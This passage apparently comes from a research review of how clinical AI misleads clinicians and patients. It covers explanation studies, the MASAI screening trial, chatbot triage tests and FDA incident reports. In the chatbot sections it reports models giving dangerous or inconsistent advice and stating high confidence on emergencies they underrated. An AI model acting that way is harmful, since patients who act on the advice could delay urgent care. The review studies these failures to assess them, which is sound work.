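*Care to Explain?* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) compared two kinds of AI explanation. A "local" explanation, such as a heat map, points to a place in the patient's image. A "global" explanation gives more general reasoning and shows similar images from earlier patients. The study tested 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system.

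When the AI's advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was incorrect, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, so neither kind of explanation protected them much. Physicians trusted local explanations more readily whether the advice was right or wrong. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how confident they felt or how useful they found the AI, so asking physicians which explanation they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

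Written explanations carry a similar risk. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared text with heat maps and a combination of both, and found that text alone led clinicians to rely too much on the AI. Bad explanations also put clinicians off correct advice, and accurate details in an explanation made wrong advice more convincing. Making explanations more accurate could therefore increase the harm from any remaining wrong predictions.

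In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), radiologists were most accurate when an LLM set out its reasoning step by step. Their accuracy was 12.2% higher than without an LLM and 7.2% higher than with the LLM's answer alone. A list of alternative diagnoses helped less. Step-by-step reasoning gives radiologists claims they can compare with the image, although Anthropic's tests of written reasoning suggest that it leaves out some of what influenced the answer.

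*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) found both good and bad effects. The study tested CORONET, a model that helps decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. It gives a score from 0 to 3 and recommends admission above 1. The 23 participants judged five invented patients with the score alone, then five more with the score, a chart of the inputs that had raised or lowered it, and a plot of earlier patients, including some the model had got wrong.

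For some participants, the explanations reinforced what they already believed, increased their reliance on the model, or made it more work to use. The study also reports that explanations reduced automation bias, helped with ambiguous cases, and taught less experienced staff new things. Average trust, satisfaction and understanding did not change significantly. The finding on automation bias is weak because each half of the experiment had just one patient for whom the model was wrong. The two halves used different patients for this, and the one with an explanation always came later, so any difference could be due to the case, practice or the explanation.

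CORONET recommended sending those two patients home because it assesses only the severity of COVID-19, but both needed a hospital bed because of complications of cancer treatment. A chart of the model's inputs could not have shown these complications, because they were not among the inputs. A clinician who knew what the model was for could have caught the error without any explanation of the score. Of the 23 participants, 22 also wanted to know how uncertain the recommendation was, which CORONET didn't show.

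### Opacity, trust and inexperience

Wrong AI advice clearly lowers clinicians' accuracy. To find out why, researchers have to vary one suspected cause while holding the others fixed, and most of these experiments varied only one or two causes.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they compared between existing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Accuracy of advice; AI or human label | Radiologists and other doctors |
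| Dratsch and colleagues | Accuracy of advice | Three levels of experience |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Standard or biased model; heat map or none | |
| Prinster and Mahmood | Accuracy of advice; type of explanation; AI's stated confidence | Radiologists and other doctors |
| Qazi and colleagues | Errors or no errors in ChatGPT's advice | |

Jabbour and colleagues give the most direct evidence about opacity, and it suggests that heat maps do little to help clinicians notice errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a brain-imaging study with a consistent result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to only 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. But a heat map is a post-hoc explanation of a model that remains opaque. None of these experiments used an interpretable model instead, so they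 don't properly test Rudin's case for such models. CORONET doesn't test it either, because it averages many decision trees and its chart is also post-hoc.

There is less evidence about inflated trust than one might expect. Changing the label on advice from "AI" to "experienced radiologist" changed what radiologists thought of it but not their accuracy, which is some evidence against the idea that a machine's prestige causes the errors. No study in the table tested hype itself. A simple test would be to tell one group of clinicians that a model is 99% accurate and another that it is 80% accurate, give both the same advice, and count how many planted errors each group accepts.

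The evidence on inexperience is consistent, but researchers can't randomly assign experience to doctors. Senior radiologists may differ from junior ones in other ways, such as having less to fear from disagreeing with a suggestion.

### Changing how the advice arrives

Gaube and colleagues suggest giving AI advice only on request, because a doctor who sees it first may look for evidence that confirms it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with 70 clinicians. A specially adapted GPT model and the clinician diagnosed the case independently, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. In one version the AI gave its opinion first, and in the other the clinician did.

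Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant, so the trial does not support the common advice that doctors should always commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. However, the trial measured overall accuracy, and the order might matter more in cases where the AI is wrong. The AI alone scored 90%, so a small trial would include few such cases.

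Another approach is to have the software list conditions instead of giving a single verdict. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that sets out several possible treatments, what must be true before each can go ahead, and what to do if it isn't. In the study, 250 physicians in China wrote plans for difficult cases. On a 100-point measure of how fully their plans met experts' requirements, they scored 53 alone, 61 with a reference tool that used the same medical knowledge, and 66 with the new system. More than half of the improvement came with the reference tool. Several of the researchers work for the company behind the system. They planted no errors, so the study can't show whether listing conditions makes wrong advice easier to catch. It might, since a doctor can check a condition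 such as "only if the lungs can tolerate radiation" against the patient's test results.

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reaches its conclusions, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Showing probabilities would give CORONET's users what they asked for, but it works only if the probabilities are accurate, and a model that has learned a shortcut can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

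### From invented cases to patients

Participants in these experiments may rely on AI advice more or less than they would on a ward. They risk nothing by choosing a wrong answer, and they can't examine the patient, call a colleague or wait an hour to see what happens. These differences probably make them rely on the advice more. But someone answering a survey at home can take as long as she likes, which could make her rely on it less than a doctor who has forty patients and no time to think.

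The frequency of errors can also affect how carefully clinicians check the advice. A quarter of the advice in the chest X-ray study was wrong, as were 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten. Clinicians who see errors that often may become suspicious. If a real model failed once in 200 cases, they might stop checking altogether, so the experiments could understate how much each error reduces accuracy while greatly exaggerating the number of errors. The sepsis alerts described earlier had the opposite problem, because most were false and staff had good reason to ignore them.

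Experimenters also choose which errors to plant. Some of the X-rays in Gaube and colleagues' study had abnormalities in places that doctors are known to overlook, such as behind the heart. Doctors will catch more errors than the experiments suggest if real models fail mostly on images that are easy for people, and fewer if the models fail mostly on images that doctors also find hard.

These studies therefore give good evidence that wrong advice can mislead clinicians of every level of experience, but they are a poor guide to how many patients it harms. Measuring that requires trials that compare real patients treated with and without the model. In one colorectal cancer study that Qi and colleagues list, 19.1% of patients had serious complications after surgery when a model's risk prediction guided their care, compared with 28.0% under standard care. But the study did not assign patients at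 random, and only 194 were treated with the model's help.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on patients comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women. For half of them, a deep learning model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for the riskier images, marks on suspicious areas. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

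The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers include tumors that the screening missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
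| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was not much worse on this measure, and it shows that, but it leaves open whether AI was better. The higher sensitivity does not by itself show a benefit, because it counts every cancer found at screening. If some of the extra cancers were slow-growing tumors that would never have caused trouble, finding them would raise the sensitivity without helping the women.

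The MASAI trial is consistent with the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because the experiment measured the effect of wrong advice, while MASAI measured the total effect of all the advice. Some Swedish radiologists may well have missed cancers because the model gave a low score. If so, the cancers that the model helped them find offset those misses.

The result supports London's view that a hospital can justify using an opaque model by testing it on patients. But MASAI compared AI with no AI, so it can't show whether an interpretable model would have done better or worse. It also tested only one model in one country's screening program, where a second radiologist read the riskiest images. A hospital that used the same software without the second radiologist could not rely on the result.

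### Loss of skill

Doctors who work with AI for months may become worse at working without it, and a trial like MASAI could also miss this harm. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four colonoscopy centers in Poland that had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, either in the three months before the centers introduced it or in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

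The study was observational, so the fall may have other causes. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and so searched less actively when it was off. That would fit the eye-tracking results, and the habit might wear off quickly.

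Clinicians can override a mistaken model only if they can reach the right answer without the model. If the Polish finding holds up, a hospital can't assume that its doctors will keep catching the model's mistakes as well as they did when it was introduced. A randomized trial could check this by having some doctors use AI all the time and others work without it one week in four, then testing both groups with the AI off.

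## User studies and surveys of what patients, clinicians and hospitals understand

OpenAI reports that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Someone who asks a chatbot about her symptoms at home has no doctor to override a wrong answer. She has to decide which symptoms to mention, judge the reply and choose what to do next. Researchers usually use invented illnesses to study how well people manage this, so that a wrong answer can't hurt anyone.

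### Ten invented illnesses

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, which described conditions such as gallstones or a bleed around the brain and included irrelevant personal details. The participant then chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

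The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs or, as a control, whatever source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models without a participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, given the full case |
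|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ (Cohere) | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in a little under half of its answers.

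The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full case, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Roughly half of those correct suggestions were missing from the participants' final answers, or more than half if some participants got the answer from their own knowledge.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Bean told KIOS that people "don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model", whereas doctors learn to ask about symptoms that a patient wouldn't think to mention.

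The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model's advice included calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Two participants described the bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

Opacity explains little of the first loss. A participant has to know that a stiff neck matters in order to mention it, but she doesn't need to know how the LLM works. Opacity may better explain the two headache conversations, since nobody could have predicted from the wording which message would get the dangerous reply. Bean and colleagues point out that this sensitivity to small changes makes it hard for users to learn how a model behaves.

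The study also found that a model's high exam score did not mean that people using it would do well. The researchers gave the models 236 exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Tests with simulated patients, played by an LLM, didn't reproduce the problem either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. A company that tests its chatbot only on exam questions and simulated patients could therefore make exaggerated claims about it and believe them.

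None of this shows that chatbots lead people to choose worse care than a web search does. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in the KIOS report that chatbot advice is "substantially better than nothing" for people who can't easily get medical care. The study doesn't contradict his claim, because its control group could use the internet, but it does suggest that a good public website may be a good alternative to a chatbot. The participants also weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each for taking part. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to do so.

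### Telling good answers from bad ones

The model suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants chose only slightly better than chance.

Some of Bean's participants relied on poor clues. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to rate their own confidence when judging the urgency of psychiatric cases. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency the chatbots underestimated. A patient who judged replies by their confidence would have caught none of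 those errors. Another of Bean's participants used a better check, apparently holding back one detail of the case to compare with the model's suggestions later.

People may also judge medical advice by how much it resembles the care they are used to. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, one chatbot advised rest. A participant called this advice "too passive", since anyone can rest without being told to. Another wrongly thought antibiotics would help even with a viral illness. The participants were mostly comparing the advice with past treatment and with how their own doctors talk. Explaining how the model works would not correct this kind of misunderstanding, because it is not about software.

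People's stated views of chatbots don't reliably predict whether they will follow the advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found experiments in which people said they would follow a chatbot less readily than a doctor, but this evidence was mostly about intentions rather than observed behaviour. The radiologists who rated AI advice as worse than human advice still followed it just as often. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study by Shekar and colleagues, *People overtrust AI-generated medical advice despite low accuracy*, as evidence that patients act on an LLM's advice whether or not it is good.

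### ChatGPT Health and the emergency room

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, tested it two days later, when it ran on a model called GPT-5-mini thinking. They wrote 60 short case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend's opinion. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. For half of the cases, three physicians had decided that only one level was right:

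| Right advice | Cases | Responses | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

News reports focused on the last row, which shows that ChatGPT Health missed half of emergencies. That row is based on four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other classic emergencies, the chatbot missed none in 128 responses. Pooling the two tests gives a miss rate of about 17%, but neither test's mix of cases represents the emergencies people actually ask about.

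Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told KIOS that the chatbot did well on textbook emergencies but struggled when the danger depended on how an illness would develop. The written explanations fit this account. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but advised waiting because he was "still speaking in full sentences". A doctor could see that the advice didn't follow from the evidence, but a patient would probably find the explanation reassuring.

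A friend's opinion also affected the advice. Where two adjacent levels of urgency were both acceptable, adding a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" increased the share of responses that changed level, from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all of the advice still stayed within the acceptable range.

The oddest result concerned the banner with a crisis line's number that ChatGPT Health sometimes displays. A 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills got the banner in all 16 versions of his case that described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood tests. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal patients, and it was less reliable for patients who had thought of a method than for one who had not. Because these failures follow no pattern that users could guess, users can't learn to allow for them.

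### The same cases with a different answer format

OpenAI objected that the test did not represent how people use ChatGPT. The prompt instructed the chatbot to choose a letter from A to D, to use only the information in the message and not to ask questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered their test lenient because real patients leave things out, but real patients can also answer the chatbot's questions.

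Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had an LLM rewrite the cases in a patient's words, with a physician checking that the facts and the urgency stayed the same. For the four emergency descriptions, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough was:

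| | Model picks a letter | Model answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | 20.8% | 50.0% |

Two other LLMs judged the prose answers by converting them into letters. When the message described diabetic ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The LLM judges often scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours", which counts as a miss. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers without knowing the scores considered the two answers from these disputed cases safe and appropriate. The physician also doubted that an asthma patient who can still speak in full sentences always needs the emergency department.

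The format can raise or lower the score. In an earlier experiment by the same team with a different asthma case, three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers but chose the letter for emergency care in at most 6 of 25 attempts. The team first concluded that natural conversation improves a model's performance, but withdrew that claim after the larger test.

So 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail someone in an emergency. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues don't show that the product is safe. They didn't test ChatGPT Health, only one physician audited the answers, and in every format most answers to the asthma case without test results recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. Also, 60% of the prose answers made the decision to seek emergency care depend on something the patient had to check or report. That is sensible advice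 for someone who owns a ketone meter and follows the whole plan. But Bean's participants often left out of their answers even the name of a medical condition mentioned in the conversation, so patients may miss much of a plan that depends on several checks.

A better test would score the model's final advice after letting it ask questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) partly does this by counting a request for missing information, with brief safety precautions, as the right response to some messages.

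### Newer models, tested without people

OpenAI responded to the study by Bean and colleagues by saying it had phased out the model they tested. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a spokesperson cited internal data showing that newer models were much less likely to make common mistakes, including errors in potentially urgent situations. But a family doctor who co-wrote the study said in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that tests of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

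Newer tests of chatbots' medical advice have had mixed results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. For the high-risk questions, the advice was not urgent enough in 8% of responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1, though each percentage comes from only 50 responses. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small British pilot, found that ChatGPT and Gemini recognized all five emergencies but sometimes recommended more urgent care than minor problems needed.

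These tests can't settle the argument, because they give complete, well-written cases directly to the model. The 2024 models also named conditions well when they had the full case, but people using them still did badly. Someone would have to repeat Bean's experiment with newer models to find out whether they have fixed the problem. An LLM that asked good questions before answering could plausibly fix much of the first loss, and one that ended with a single clear instruction might reduce the second.

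### Patients who consult a chatbot and then see a doctor

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that followed patients into real appointments, whereas experiments with invented cases end when the participant picks an answer. The researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot and then looked at what their physicians did. They compared everyone who was offered the chatbot with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. This avoids the common problem that people who choose to consult a chatbot may be more worried or more ill than people who don't.

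Physicians ordered more diagnostic tests and prescribed less medication for patients with access to the chatbot. In the months after the experiment, these patients were still getting more tests, by 1.6 percentage points, but the difference in prescribing faded. Physicians didn't change how they treated their other patients.

The researchers decline to say whether patients were better off. Extra tests can find a disease early or cause needless expense and worry, and a missing prescription may be one the patient needed. But the experiment shows that a chatbot can affect treatment through a patient, even when the physician never sees its answer. A physician who wants to guard against a chatbot's mistakes would have to ask whether the patient has used one.

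None of these studies measures whether misunderstanding a chatbot makes people sicker, though it plausibly could. Bean and colleagues measured understanding, but not in cases of real illness. *Directional AI Advice* measured tests and prescriptions but did not separate out the patients who had misunderstood. Establishing a link between understanding and health would take a trial that taught a randomly chosen group of patients how to question a chatbot, tested what they had learned, and then followed their health.

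### An expert ranking of hazards

ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical devices and investigates accidents, ranked chatbot misuse first for 2026 in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. A sudden loss of access to electronic systems and patient records ranked second, and substandard or fake medical products ranked third.

The ranking is an expert judgment rather than a measured rate of injury, so first place doesn't mean that chatbots injured more people than fake medicines did. ECRI's staff draw on accident investigations, databases of reported problems and their own tests. Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* also lists surveys of ECRI's members and reviews of published research. A new technology with millions of users can reasonably top such a list before anyone has counted the injuries it causes.

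ECRI's examples include chatbots that suggested wrong diagnoses and invented body parts. In one of its tests, a chatbot approved placing a surgical electrode over the patient's shoulder blade, where it could cause burns. A nurse or technician would ask about electrode placement, so the hazard isn't confined to patients at home. ECRI deliberately left out chatbots made for health care, such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether those products are safer than general chatbots.

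### What clinicians report and what they know

A survey of clinicians can measure use, confidence or knowledge, which are easy to confuse. Of the surveys described earlier, the American Medical Association's measured use, KLAS's measured whether clinicians had guidance, and the survey of Epic's summary tool measured, among other things, how comfortable clinicians were relying on it. None of these surveys shows whether clinicians know how often a tool is wrong.

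Doctors who used the rare-disease model RaDaR were often sure of wrong diagnoses, so asking clinicians how confident they are is a poor substitute for testing what they know. A test could be very short. Michigan Medicine, for example, could have asked its staff what share of patients flagged by Epic's old sepsis model had sepsis (about one in eight). Comparing each clinician's answer with the alerts he or she later dismissed would show whether people who know a model's limits override it more wisely. That would be much more useful than another survey of how comfortable clinicians feel.

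Staff can know that number only if the hospital has worked it out. Adoption figures count all hospitals that have a tool, whether or not they have checked it. ECRI advises hospitals to train their clinicians, audit the tools regularly and set up committees to oversee AI. The audit has to come before the training, because otherwise the trainers have only the vendor's figures to teach.

Patients often depend on someone else to tell them that a model played a part in their care, and doctors may have a reason not to mention it. The review of chatbot studies cites experiments in which people trusted a physician less, and were less inclined to seek care, when they read that the physician used AI to help with the diagnosis. If real patients react the same way, doctors risk losing some of their patients' trust by disclosing the model. But patients who don't know a model was used have no reason to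 ask whether it was wrong.

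## Incident reports, recalls and case reports

Researchers can't plant errors in a real patient's care, so most of the evidence that clinical AI has injured people comes from reports filed after something went wrong. In the United States, reports about medical devices go to the FDA, which publishes them in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. These reports can reveal a hazard that nobody thought to test for, but they rarely establish what caused an injury.

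### How a report reaches the FDA

Suppose a surgical navigation system shows an instrument in the wrong place and the surgeon damages an artery. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the hospital has 10 working days to tell the manufacturer about a serious injury. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA, or five working days if the fault needs urgent action to protect the public. If the surgeon notices the error before anyone is hurt, the hospital doesn't have to report it, but can do so voluntarily.

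| Who must report | A death | A serious injury | A malfunction that could cause either if it happened again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | No duty |

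A doctor's office has none of these duties. The rules also apply only to medical devices, so an injury that followed advice from a general chatbot would not ordinarily trigger them.

A manufacturer must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that its device "may have caused or contributed to". This low standard lets the FDA learn of a hazard before anyone has proved it, but a report is therefore neither a finding nor an admission that the device was at fault.

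The FDA planned to replace MAUDE by the end of May 2026 with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single system for all the products the agency regulates. The handover may have taken longer, since The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still drew on MAUDE in July. According to Boldrick and Fitzgerald's *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction* (2026), MAUDE's public search covers only ten years and returns at most 500 records at a time. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the new system doesn't change who must report, and warns that easier access may lead more people to misread the data. The law firm Reed Smith reproduces an FDA caution that AEMS data alone cannot establish how often an event happens, whether it is becoming more common, or how two products compare.

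### What the entries on AI devices contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 823 AI devices and 943 reports linked to them from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. This doesn't show that they are worse than other products, because more people may use them or their makers may report more diligently.

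About 91% of the reports concerned malfunctions, 84 concerned injuries and two concerned deaths. Both people who died owned the glucose meter, but neither report gave any reason to think the meter was involved. One injury report described a heart analysis that wrongly came back clear for a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company investigated and blamed a human analyst instead of the software. A count of deaths and injuries in the database would therefore include some that had nothing to do with AI.

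Many reports also lack basic facts, and the gaps are larger for AI devices than for devices in general:

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The missing locations are a particular problem for AI. The pneumonia model from New York did much worse in Indiana, and nobody could detect a pattern like that from reports that don't identify the hospital.

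In a more recent count, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115, or about 8%, mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming. This percentage is a poor estimate of how often AI caused the problem, because some faults may have been in non-AI code, and someone who saw only a wrong result might not have mentioned software.

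Babic and colleagues cite an earlier study of reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that user errors were especially likely to cause harm. Patients were harmed in 10 of the 18 events that arose from how people used a device, compared with 33 of the 248 that arose from the device itself. This fits the idea that limited understanding leads to injuries. But 18 is a small number, and people may be reluctant to report their own mistakes unless somebody gets hurt, which would produce the same pattern.

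### The TruDi navigation system

The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before that, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100, in which at least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument.

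The reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25 a year, roughly a ninefold increase. To see what that could mean, it helps to break the number down:

$$\text{reports per year} = \text{operations per year} \times \text{problems per operation} \times \text{reports per problem}$$

Reuters gives no figures for how many operations used TruDi or how often problems were reported, so the rise in reports doesn't show whether, or by how much, the system became less safe. If surgeons used TruDi in three times as many operations after 2021, and each problem was three times as likely to be reported, the total would rise ninefold with no change in safety. If neither of those had changed, each operation would have become about nine times as likely to go wrong. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

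The rise in reported injuries, from one to at least 10, is somewhat more worrying. Hospitals must report serious injuries but not malfunctions, so a change in reporting habits is less likely to explain it. Chance is also unlikely to explain it if the number of operations stayed about the same, but a large increase in use could.

Even if TruDi did become more dangerous, the AI might not be the reason. Acclarent said the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the reports concern the instrument's position, which could be wrong because of the AI or a fault in tracking the instrument. Morgan & Morgan's *Dangerous Medical Device Recall* describes a recall of TruDi over the risk that it would be inaccurate when hospitals combined certain versions of its components. The description doesn't mention AI, although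 Morgan & Morgan is a law firm looking for injured clients and has no obvious reason to play down AI's role.

Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in Texas have sued. Erin Ralph, who had her operation in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, who injured an artery that supplies the brain. Donna Fernihough makes a similar claim about her operation in May 2023. She also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. If she can prove this, her case would link hype directly to an injury, which none of the audits of marketing claims could do.

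Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the claims, partly because a court order keeps some of the evidence confidential. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the cases are not independent evidence about the device. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026, and no outcome appears to have become public since.

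The most useful evidence would be a record of what TruDi displayed during each operation, together with scans showing where the damage was. An expert could then work out whether the display was wrong and whether the AI features were in use. The FDA's public database doesn't contain such records, but a court can order a company to hand them over.

### Medtronic's heart monitors

Doctors implant Medtronic's small LINQ heart monitors under the skin. The company's AI classifies apparent abnormal rhythms as real or false, which spares doctors many false alerts. At least 16 reports to the FDA claimed that the monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses, and none mentioned an injury.

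Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 episodes and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying data, and had told the FDA that some came from "user confusion". It declined to explain fully what had happened in each episode.

Medtronic may well be right, since it has data that outsiders lack, and a doctor can easily mistake a display fault for a missed rhythm. But it has an interest in the answer, and nobody else can check whether that answer is correct. A display fault or a confused user could also leave a patient untreated, so the product may be unsafe even if the algorithm worked correctly. Medtronic acknowledges in its own literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms. The 16 reports can't show how often this happens, because a missed rhythm produces no alert and a doctor would have to discover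 it some other way.

### Recalls

A recall is better evidence of a fault than a report, because the manufacturer has acted on the problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had been recalled, with 182 recalls between them. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost functions for 44.

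The best-known finding is that 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance. That was about double the figure for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which Lee and colleagues took from an earlier study covering 2008 to 2017. The comparison is about how early the recalls came, but Reuters describes it as twice the "recall rate", which makes it sound as though AI devices were twice as likely to be recalled.

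It may also exaggerate the difference. Many AI devices were new in 2024, and a device cleared in 2023 could have had an early recall by then but not one in its fifth year. Allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of AI devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. These figures suggest that problems tend to appear early, but the study gives no matching figures for other devices. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

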